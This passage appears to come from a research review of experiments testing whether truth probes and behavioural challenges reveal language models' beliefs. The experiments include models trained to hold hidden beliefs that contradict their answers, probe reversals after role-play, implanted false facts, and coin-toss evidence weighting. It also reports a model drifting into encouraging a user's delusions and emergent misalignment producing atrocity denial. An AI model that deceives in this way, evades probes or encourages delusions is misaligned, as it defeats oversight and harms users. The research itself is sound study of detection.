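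When a probe disagrees with what a model says, the model may be misreporting what it represents or failing to use what it knows, or the probe may be measuring something else. To decide between these explanations, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, created 13 such cases by training models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney confirmed these beliefs from the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

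When 31 ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, lie detectors generally worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse. The only detector that still did well was a second model that read the written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many probes also fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. Probes therefore seem to work worst in these cases, where researchers most need an alternative to the model's own answer.

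## Probe experiments on conversations and role-play

Two studies from 2026 used probes on models that had taken on a role, and their results seem to conflict on how much context changes a model's representation of truth. Lampinen and colleagues found that after some conversations, a probe scored false answers as true and true answers as false. Sturgeon and colleagues had models speak as Charles Darwin and other historical figures, and found that a probe still placed those figures' mistaken beliefs near other false statements.

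### Training a probe on "opposite day"

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used two kinds of yes/no question, with yes and no correct equally often. Generic questions were about basic science or the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Topical questions were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences).

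For each question, the researchers wrote "Yes" into the model's turn in one copy of the context and "No" in another, and recorded the activations at that word. The probe could therefore score both answers, including the one that the model would not have given. They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score in log-odds, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, a⁻ is the incorrect one, and the sum runs over all the questions in a set. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. The margin is negative when the incorrect answers score higher overall. It can be positive even if the probe classifies every answer as false, because it measures only the difference between scores. For example, a question with scores of −1 and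 −4 adds 3.

The short "opposite day" script reversed the scores of a probe trained with an empty context. In the script, the model agrees that it is opposite day by saying that it isn't, then says that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After this script, Gemma answered 11.8% of generic science questions correctly, down from 99.0%. The script also reversed the scores of a probe for ethical and unethical answers.

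Lampinen and colleagues made the probe more robust by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to its training data, still labelled by factual truth. A direction that tracked the expected answer rather than the truth would misclassify half of the training examples. They used this probe in the later conversation experiments.

### Replayed conversations

One conversation was a published exchange from 2024 in which a person discusses consciousness with a different model. Lampinen and colleagues changed the model's name to Gemma and gave Gemma the text as if it had written those replies. The other was a script by Google's Gemini in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god.

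In both cases, the margin for topical questions became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
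| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the conversations, the model's answers changed in much the same way as the probe scores. They stayed accurate on science but became mostly wrong on the topic of the conversation. This makes the probe less informative than it first appears, because a probe that had learned to ignore opposite day but otherwise followed whatever the model was about to say would have given the same results.

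The probe's scores on generic questions also stayed stable partly because of how the researchers chose which layer to use. They tested the probe on generic questions in several contexts, including the conversations themselves, which favours layers where those scores change little. However, the pattern was similar in all layers from about a third of the way through the model. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, was less reliable. Even when it classified generic questions well with an empty context, it often did worse than chance on them after a long conversation.

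The margin also reversed when Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, while they repeated the user's side as closely as possible. The flip therefore did not depend on someone else having written the model's lines.

The consciousness questions are also harder to interpret because the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" refers to. If the model is playing a conscious machine, "yes" is correct for that character, and a probe's result could reverse without any change in what the model represents about itself. The chakras conversation was meant to provide less ambiguous questions, and its result is harder to explain this way.

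### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's scores swung back and forth depending on which side it was speaking for. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a deeper change in knowledge or belief.

They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topical margin moved considerably back towards the truth but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the generic margin shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly.

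The experiments with stories make it less likely that the model swings back and forth in a debate simply because the last thing it read persuaded it. In these experiments, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one. After a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the scores on related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious had more effect, but still much less than the conversations in which the model had spoken as a conscious Gemma. The stories and conversations also differ in other ways, and there were only two stories.

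The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Small models may be less likely to take on a role, or they may make poorer use of a long context. Like Gemma, Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty context. That is about chance, so the researchers could not test whether a conversation changed its view.

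### Steering before and after a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate probe for steering, because the main probe reads activations after the answer is already in the text and so cannot show what caused it. The separate probe was trained on the token just before the model replies, to predict whether the correct answer is "yes". With an empty context, adding the probe's direction to the activations made Gemma answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same addition made Gemma answer "no" more often to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed the answers towards "yes".

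An intervention tested in short contexts can backfire in a long one, and success in one long context does not guarantee success in another. It is less clear what the reversal means for belief, because it could happen whether the representation of truth had flipped or survived. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every topical question wrong. If its answers were the opposite of what it represented as true, pushing that representation towards "true" would make it answer "no".

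### Historical characters and their mistakes

It can be hard to say what a fictional character should believe. Sturgeon and colleagues avoided this by using 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, a model wrote sets of 120 statements that differed in whether they are true by today's standards and whether the character would have accepted them. These are examples for Darwin in 1882.

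| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An invisible aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The most important comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which were matched by topic. If role-play changes what the model represents as true, statements about the aether should move towards the true statements, while statements that the Sun orbits the Earth should stay where they were.

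The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with probes trained on the plain statements from Marks and Tegmark's work. They brought out each character in four ways:

- a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) describing the person, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context
- further training on the character's replies to 300 ordinary prompts
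- Open Character Training, a more intensive method designed to give a model a lasting character

Llama took on the character in 100% of identity checks after the prompt and 98.4% after the training on replies. With 32 biographical examples, the average was 50.4%, because Llama adopted famous characters 80% to 100% of the time but never adopted some obscure ones. The average result for examples therefore includes many cases in which there was no role-play to measure.

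### A gap between two kinds of falsehood

Sturgeon and colleagues calculated how far the score of the character's false beliefs moved and subtracted how far the score of other falsehoods moved. A positive difference means that the model treated the character's false beliefs more favourably than other falsehoods, but not necessarily that it came to treat them as true.

Llama's scores at layer 30 show why. Under the system prompt, scores for the character's false beliefs fell by 0.91 and those for the other falsehoods fell by 1.88, so the gap was −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. Both kinds of statement moved away from "true", but the character's false beliefs moved less. Scores for uncontroversial truths also fell, by 2.38.

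A drop in the scores of all statements at once probably comes more from the change of format than from Darwin. The researchers trained the probe on bare sentences and then used it on chat-formatted text. In tests on that format, the probe no longer separated true statements from false ones between layers 24 and 30 of Llama, but at layer 56 it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. The gaps at layer 56 are therefore more trustworthy: 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for 32 examples, 0.93 for training on replies and 0.56 for Open Character Training.

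These gaps were very consistent. The system prompt gap was positive for all 15 characters and more than eight times as large as its standard deviation across them. This ratio reflects how alike the characters were but gives little indication of how far the statements moved. To measure that distance, the researchers used a calibrated scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The table gives the results for Qwen 3 8B, all obtained with the probe from the original model.

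| Method | Calibrated gap | Characters with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.033 | 9 of 15 |
| 32 biographical examples | 0.033 | 12 of 15 |
| Training on replies | 0.089 | 14 of 15 |
| Open Character Training | 0.050 | 14 of 15 |

A prompt or a set of examples therefore separated the two kinds of falsehood by about 3% of the distance between false and true. Even the direction is uncertain for the prompt, since 15 coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 30% of the time. On Llama, the calibrated gap after training on replies was 0.08 at layer 30, and the character's false beliefs stayed close to the other falsehoods.

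Two further results suggest that the model had not adopted the character's worldview. Truths that the character would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin, did not fall significantly further than truths the character would have accepted. This held whether the researchers used a prompt, examples or training on replies. They also trained a separate probe to distinguish the character's false beliefs from other falsehoods. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The activations contain information about what someone like Darwin would endorse, and this is largely separate from the information about what is true.

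The control experiments make the small effect of the examples harder to attribute to role-play. On Llama, facts about the right character produced a gap of 0.88, facts about the other 14 characters produced 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts about neutral subjects produced about 0.33. A generic radio engineer from the 1930s had the largest gap of any character, and Nixon had one of the smallest. Old-fashioned biographical material in general may account for much of this, though the Llama figures come from layer 30, where the probe was unreliable. On Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

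### Challenging the character

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the models would stand by their claims. After a model asserted one of the character's false beliefs, the user challenged it with a reply such as "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model then judged whether the first had defended the claim, withdrawn it or hedged.

Llama trained on a character's replies defended the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time. It defended truths the character knew in 64.9% of cases, so it did not give in to every challenge. When a follow-up question depended on the false belief, its answer agreed with that belief in 34.5% of cases. The figures for Qwen were 17.3% and 26.4%. Models given only a prompt or examples defended these beliefs even less often.

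The models often backed down without dropping the role. In one exchange, the model speaking as Darwin says that the aether carries light. When challenged, it admits, still as Darwin, that it is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This looks like weak commitment to the claim, but it may also be good acting. The researchers had described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and the real Darwin might well have answered the same way, so challenging a character partly tests the character's temperament.

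Open Character Training had a deeper effect. After this training, Llama defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, compared with 13.5% for other falsehoods, and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The calibrated gap at layer 56 was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model but only 0.04 with the original probe, because the training had rotated the truth direction.

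The strongest effects came from a comparison group with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, leads a model to express harmful views on many other subjects. On Llama, false statements denying historical atrocities moved 29% of the way from false to true, while ordinary factual errors moved 1%. The model defended its harmful falsehoods 56% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary truths. This shows that the probes and challenge tests can detect large changes, so insensitive measurements alone don't explain the small effects of prompting.

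The two kinds of measurement also agreed somewhat on individual statements. Among the models trained on a character's replies, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, though, so a probe score poorly predicts whether a model will defend a particular claim.

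### How the designs differ

Neither group thinks that playing a role changes what the model knows about the world, but they disagree about what a probe detects while the model is in character. Lampinen and colleagues hold that the representation changes to match the role, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that it still mostly reflects the facts. The table compares their experimental designs.

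| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B |
| Probe training | Yes/no answers in a chat, with and without opposite day | Plain true and false statements |
| Point of measurement | The word "Yes" or "No" | The end of a whole statement |
| Who makes the claim | The model | The user |
| Topic | Consciousness, chakras | Outdated science and other period beliefs |
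| Context | Conversations of several turns | A system prompt or up to 32 short examples |
| Score | True answers compared with false ones | One kind of falsehood compared with another |

Some of the conflict comes from the difference between the scores. A negative margin means that false answers score higher than true ones, but one kind of falsehood can score higher than another without either scoring higher than the truths. The closest equivalent of Lampinen and colleagues' margin would compare the falsehoods Darwin would accept with the truths he would reject.

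Who makes the claim may matter a great deal. A "Yes" in the model's own turn is spoken by whatever character the model is playing, whereas a user's statement that an aether carries light is someone else's words, so there is less reason to expect the model to process it as its character's opinion. Von Klinski and colleagues make a related point, that the study of historical figures leaves open whether the model would make these statements itself.

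### What later experiments rule out

Von Klinski and colleagues tested statements in the model's own turn, using Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and the newer Gemma 4 31B. The models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers then placed both answers after the same one-line character prompt and measured how often a probe scored the true answer above the false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

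The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the probe. One probe, trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or untruthful, scored only 20% on Gemma 3, which means it usually rated the character's false answers higher. Another was trained on data that included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, similar to opposite day. It scored 90% on Gemma 3, 98% on Llama and 99% on Gemma 4.

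The true answers in this test came from the assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could have relied partly on their different tones. But on Llama, the best probe also got every comparison right when the two answers differed only in a number and the false one matched the character's private belief.

A probe built in nearly the same way as the one used for the historical figures scored only 61% on Llama. This counts less against Sturgeon and colleagues than it might seem, because von Klinski and colleagues read the probe at layer 18, and the earlier study had already found that such a probe needs a much deeper layer to work on chats. Reading the probe at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the score to 90%. Where the probe is read can therefore affect the result as much as anything in the context.

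These results make several explanations of the conflict less likely. Gemma can keep track of the truth while playing a role, and putting the claim in the model's own turn is not enough to reverse a well-trained probe. Training the probe on contrary instructions does not fully explain the conflict either, since Lampinen and colleagues also did this and still saw the scores reverse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) still supports the view that a probe's training data matters a lot. In its tests, truth directions ranged from general to highly specific, and a probe trained on many kinds of truth and lying together worked where probes trained on a single kind often failed.

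The remaining differences between the two experiments on Gemma 3 are the topic, the exact token, and whether the model received a role in one line or played it over several turns. There is some evidence that each matters. Gemma was already less accurate on consciousness and chakras than on science, and poorly established facts may be easier to overturn. The best probe also did worst on fictional worlds. It reached only 69% on Gemma 3 for the Harry Potter wizard, perhaps because the model was trained on so much text in which the wizard's claims are true.

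*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that the conversation itself matters. It reports that models were especially likely to drift from their usual assistant character when users pressed them to reflect on their own consciousness. In one long exchange, Qwen 3 32B began with careful hedging and ended up encouraging a user's delusions. It no longer encouraged them when the researchers limited how far certain activations could move. The conversation that reversed Gemma's scores was also about consciousness.

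*Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of a conversation and applied it unchanged after the user spoke again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with whichever answer the model settled on. The answers were short and factual, so reversals also occur outside mystical and philosophical subjects. But the model was small, and the probe may only be tracking which answer the model gives. Von Klinski and colleagues used only single-turn conversations and left gradual drift over longer ones to future work.

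### An experiment that could decide between them

A researcher could settle much of this with a single model, such as Gemma 3 27B, by varying each difference separately. The statements would include ideas known to be false, such as the aether or the theory that foul air causes cholera, as well as the claims about chakras. In one condition, the model would receive a one-line role. In another, it would first defend the claims in that role for several turns. In a third, it would receive an unrelated conversation of the same length. Each statement would appear once in the user's turn and once in the model's. The same probe, trained with contrary instructions, would score each statement at the answer and at the end of the turn.

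If claims about chakras reversed after a one-line role and claims about the aether did not reverse even after a long conversation, the topic would explain the conflict. If both reversed only after the long conversation, the cause would be having played the role. A reversal only in the model's own turn would suggest that the probe detects what the character is saying. If the reversal also appeared in the user's turn, that would be much stronger evidence that the context had changed how the model represents the claim.

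Playing a role over several turns seems the most likely cause, because the stories had little effect and the scores changed quickly when the model switched sides. The topic remains a serious alternative explanation, because nobody has yet used the more robust kind of probe to test settled scientific facts in such a conversation.

The experiment should also include the challenge test, which Lampinen and colleagues did not run. Suppose Gemma's scores reverse after Gemma plays a Victorian doctor in a long conversation, but it withdraws the claim about foul air as soon as the user questions it, and recommends clean water when asked how to stop an outbreak. The reversed scores would then be part of the performance. If Gemma defended the claim and recommended better ventilation, role-play would be a much less convincing explanation.

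## Tests of challenge, decisions and new evidence

Answers and probe scores measure a model at one moment. A belief should also affect later decisions, and it should change by a sensible amount when someone objects or new evidence arrives. The experiments with tool choices after debates and with challenges to historical characters tested some of this. Other experiments go further by comparing a claim in the context with a belief trained into the weights, or by calculating exactly how much a model should change its prediction.

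### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues, who gave a model the false baking temperature, wanted to know how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, which they call belief depth. A model holds a deep belief if it uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged and represents it the same way as genuine knowledge.

They chose 24 false facts for Llama 3.3 70B. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned earlier events or technical details, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

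The researchers used three methods to implant each fact: prompting, editing and training. For prompting, another model wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For editing, they used a method called AlphaEdit to change individual associations stored in the weights, such as the link between baking a cake and 350°F. For training, they used 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles and academic papers, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Only prompting works through the context, but the other two methods change the weights and so show how a more lasting belief performs in the same tests.

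Besides asking the model for the smart-oven code, Slocum and colleagues had it advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The false fact affects the estimate only indirectly, through how quickly hotter ovens wear out. Both training and prompting led the model to use most of the false facts in such tasks, but editing mostly failed to.

In some cases, the prompted and trained models were hard to tell apart. For example, one invented theory was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology and neuroscience, both models answered yes and cited the same non-existent research.

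### Prompted facts under challenge

The difference between the prompted and trained models appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged them. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text based on the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Under all these challenges, the prompted model gave up its false facts much more often than the trained model, which kept most of its own, apart from the absurd ones, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model that they were true.

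Even training did not always produce a consistent belief. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. This worked well on ordinary questions about the fact, but much less well when they also told the model to examine its own reasoning. The persuasive prompts had similar results, so ordinary questions are a poor way to tell whether a model is pretending.

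However, a model that gives up a claim when challenged may have sincerely believed it. A person who sincerely believes something they read in a single memo may also drop it on hearing that the memo was wrong. The challenges also work partly as new instructions, so the model may just be following the latest one.

Prompting looks more effective when measured by probes than when measured by challenges. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most absurd facts. A model may therefore abandon a claim under pressure even if the probe score for that claim is reversed. This is a reason for caution about the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in conversations.

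A stricter probe, however, could still pick out most of the false facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe failed only on the most plausible false facts implanted by training, which were all the events after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier events.

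A probe's ability to pick out an implanted fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the stricter probe seems to have relied partly on whether a statement looked normal. The probe also responded to features linked to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit a model that treats an implanted fact as a supposition.

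Pretending can also prevent a lasting change in belief. When the researchers labelled their training documents as false, the model still came to accept the more plausible facts. But when they trained it on chats that began with an instruction to pretend, it stopped asserting the facts once they removed the instruction. They suggest that the training changed how the model answers in the role but not in its normal character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that concerns about role-play also apply to beliefs implanted by training, and that how sensitive these beliefs are to context probably depends more on their content than on how the model acquired them.

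### Presenting a prompted fact as knowledge

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how often a model treats a fact given in the prompt as something it already knew. They placed false facts inside a special tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning.

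By this measure, the unmodified model's belief rate on simple questions was 0.09. When it went along with the fact, it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. The researchers then trained it on documents about other false facts, with each document's fact in the same tag. Training on 100 facts raised the belief rate for new facts to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86.

The figure of 0.09 probably understates how much the unmodified model accepted, since someone who says "according to this briefing, the ovens run at 450°F" may well believe the briefing. A better test is whether the model treats the claim as false internally. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that translates middle-layer activations into words. When the unmodified model processed text based on a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong"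 appeared in the lens's output more often than when the prompt contained no fact. In the model trained on thousands of prompted facts, these words appeared about as rarely for false facts as for true ones.

This result seems to conflict with the standard probe's, which classified most prompted facts as true. But the two experiments used different models and readouts, and the prompts in the Llama experiment were much more persuasive than a fact simply stated in a tag. So neither result shows that a prompt always changes a representation or never does.

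After training a model on 10,000 facts, the researchers challenged it on facts given in its prompt. They asked whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative sources disagreed. The model defended the prompted facts more often than the unmodified model did, but less often than models trained on documents about one particular fact defended that fact.

### Content and evidence weight

A model that gives up a claim easily may have been pretending, or it may have sincerely believed the claim on little evidence. To judge how firmly a model should hold a belief, researchers need a task where they can calculate the right response to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026; a different team from that of *When Context Misleads*), uses coin tosses. It distinguishes a belief's content, which is what the belief predicts now, from its weight, which is how many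 new observations it is equivalent to.

Suppose a person sees k heads in n tosses and initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is then

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads (2/4 and 21/42). If it is a head, the first person should move to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Their beliefs had the same content but different weights, and no question about the next toss could have revealed that difference beforehand.

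To measure weight in a model, Li and colleagues gave it evidence with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They varied both proportions and fitted the model's later predictions to

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is how strongly the prediction still depends on the old evidence, S is how strongly it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. The weight is

w = m · a/S

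An ideal observer sees 64 coin tosses and then 16 more. Changing the old tosses from 25% heads to 75% raises the observer's final prediction by 0.39, while the same change to the new tosses raises it by 0.098. The old evidence therefore has four times the effect of the new, so w = 16 × 4 = 64, the number of tosses behind the original belief. This value of w doesn't depend on how strongly the observer expected a fair coin at the start.

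### The same evidence as a record and a summary

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented the old tosses either as a full sequence of H's and T's or as a count of each. The order of the tosses doesn't matter for estimating the coin's bias, so 64 tosses should have a weight of 64 in either form.

Without written reasoning, 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses when presented as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The table gives the weights for five models on two questions that should lead to the same prediction.

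| Model | Heads expected in 100 tosses: record | Heads expected in 100 tosses: summary | Probability of heads on next toss: record | Probability of heads on next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were not consistently closer to 64. In Qwen3-32B, the summary was worth five times as much as the record under one question and slightly less than the record under the other.

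A more direct test gave similar results. Li and colleagues selected records and summaries that had led to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. In Qwen3-32B, it moved by the same amount after either.

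A low weight could be reasonable if the coin's bias might drift over time, because recent tosses would then be more informative. But possible drift can't explain why the same tosses should count for so much more in one form than in the other, or why the weight should depend on the question.

The layout of the new tosses also mattered. When Li and colleagues added them to the end of the original line instead of starting a new one, the tosses had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next outcome.

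Written reasoning removed most of the discrepancy. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. The original 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the model saw them as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary about 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, so its good result may depend on counting before it answers.

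### Why records and statements affect different answers

Li and colleagues measured the content of each belief in two ways. The continuation was the probability the model assigned to H as the next letter. The estimate was the number of heads it predicted in the next hundred tosses, divided by 100. They compared records of tosses with several kinds of statement, including a summary, a source's claim about the coin's probability of heads and an instruction to assume that probability.

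In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses moved the continuation by 0.74 for each unit of change in the proportion of heads, but moved the estimate by only 0.02. A probability stated by a source moved the estimate by at least half as much as the stated probability changed, but moved the continuation by only 0.01.

The likely reason is that the two readouts need different information. The model can continue a record, which is a pattern of letters, without working out a number, but to give an estimate it has to turn the record into a proportion. A stated probability is already a number that the model can repeat, but it provides no pattern to continue.

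Two further tests support this explanation. When Qwen3-8B first counted the heads in writing, its estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. When it first wrote out 16 imaginary tosses, its continuation followed an instructed probability with a slope of 0.93, compared with 0.10 without this step. Larger models could often turn a record into an estimate without writing anything first. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate followed a record with a slope of 0.97, although it counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time.

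The result of comparing in-context examples with direct claims can therefore depend on which output is measured. A researcher who looked only at Llama's continuations would conclude that the source had no effect, while one who looked only at its estimates would conclude the same about the tosses.

The question can also determine whether evidence has any effect. When Li and colleagues told the models to assume a particular probability and asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, none changed its estimate after contrary tosses, but four did when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. The first question may sound more like an exercise based on the stated assumption, and the second more like a question about the actual coin.

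### Beliefs that depend on the text

Li and colleagues propose that these models draw on the earlier text through attention each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence behind a belief. On this account, what they recover from the text determines the weight of the belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking access to the first 48 of 64 tosses left only 34% of the record's effect on the prediction and 29% of its weight. The model had already used those tosses when processing the later ones, but this was not enough to preserve their effect.

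The researchers also tested steering, which can change a prediction without adding any text. They steered the models briefly at the end of a record, so that they predicted as if the record had contained more heads or fewer. Sixteen new tosses then removed at least 88% of this change in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 76% in Qwen3-8B. The new evidence caused this drop, since an unrelated passage of the same length about a town library left the steered prediction in place. The models kept more of the differences between real records, 42% in Llama and 43% in Qwen.

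Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 40% of the change after the new tosses when the researchers steered it at 16 positions, compared with 29% for real records. Three-quarters of its layers carry information forward in a continuously updated state instead of attending to earlier text, which may explain why the change lasted. But the researchers steered only one model of this kind, so another difference between the models could also be the cause.

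These results also limit what we can infer about belief from Bigelow and colleagues' equation. They steer the model at every token it processes, whereas a brief intervention can produce the same answer at first but lose its effect after a few observations.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The coin experiments show that a model can treat the same evidence differently in two readouts. Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement between readouts in a setting where models reasoned before every answer. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

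Each case called for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. The judgements were a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 set the conditions for saying yes by giving a probability threshold, stating how bad each of two kinds of mistake would be, or offering a bet.

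Some of these decisions were equivalent. Suppose a bet gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. A person who thinks the patient has the disease with probability p expects to gain 2p − (1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above one-third. A rule to screen patients whose probability of disease is at least 33.3% and an instruction that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person should both lead to the same choices as the bet.

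Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model's answers about each case depend on one hidden number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. For a yes/no decision, they used

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

α and β depend on the decision but are the same for every case. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the other answers.

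For the strongest models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were considerably less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability was nearly as informative as asking 15 questions.

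The strongest models also applied the thresholds in much the same way whether the prompt described a rule, a cost or a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Their answers could still reflect the same degree of belief in both cases, applied inconsistently to decisions.

These results support the interpretationist view of capable models, but a simple formula that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with each threshold would also pass the test. All 16 prompts described the case in the same way, and none included a misleading article or assigned the model a role. The experiment therefore shows that a model's answers can agree within one context, but not whether they would still agree if the context changed. They would no longer agree if, for example, an article raised the stated probability of disease but left the screening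 decisions unchanged.

### Branching from shared reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether beliefs belong to a model or to a single conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without asking for a numerical answer. They then copied each piece of reasoning into five separate conversations and asked for a probability in each. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

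The beliefs depended on the reasoning that preceded an answer, as well as on the weights and the facts of the case. Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance among answers to the same case. For example, if all the answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those that followed the same reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7.

In a second experiment, they generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They then used a model's probability judgements to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its probability judgements. The two sets of answers followed either the same piece of reasoning or different pieces about the same case. Predictions were generally better when the reasoning was the same, sometimes by a wide margin, but they were still useful when it differed.

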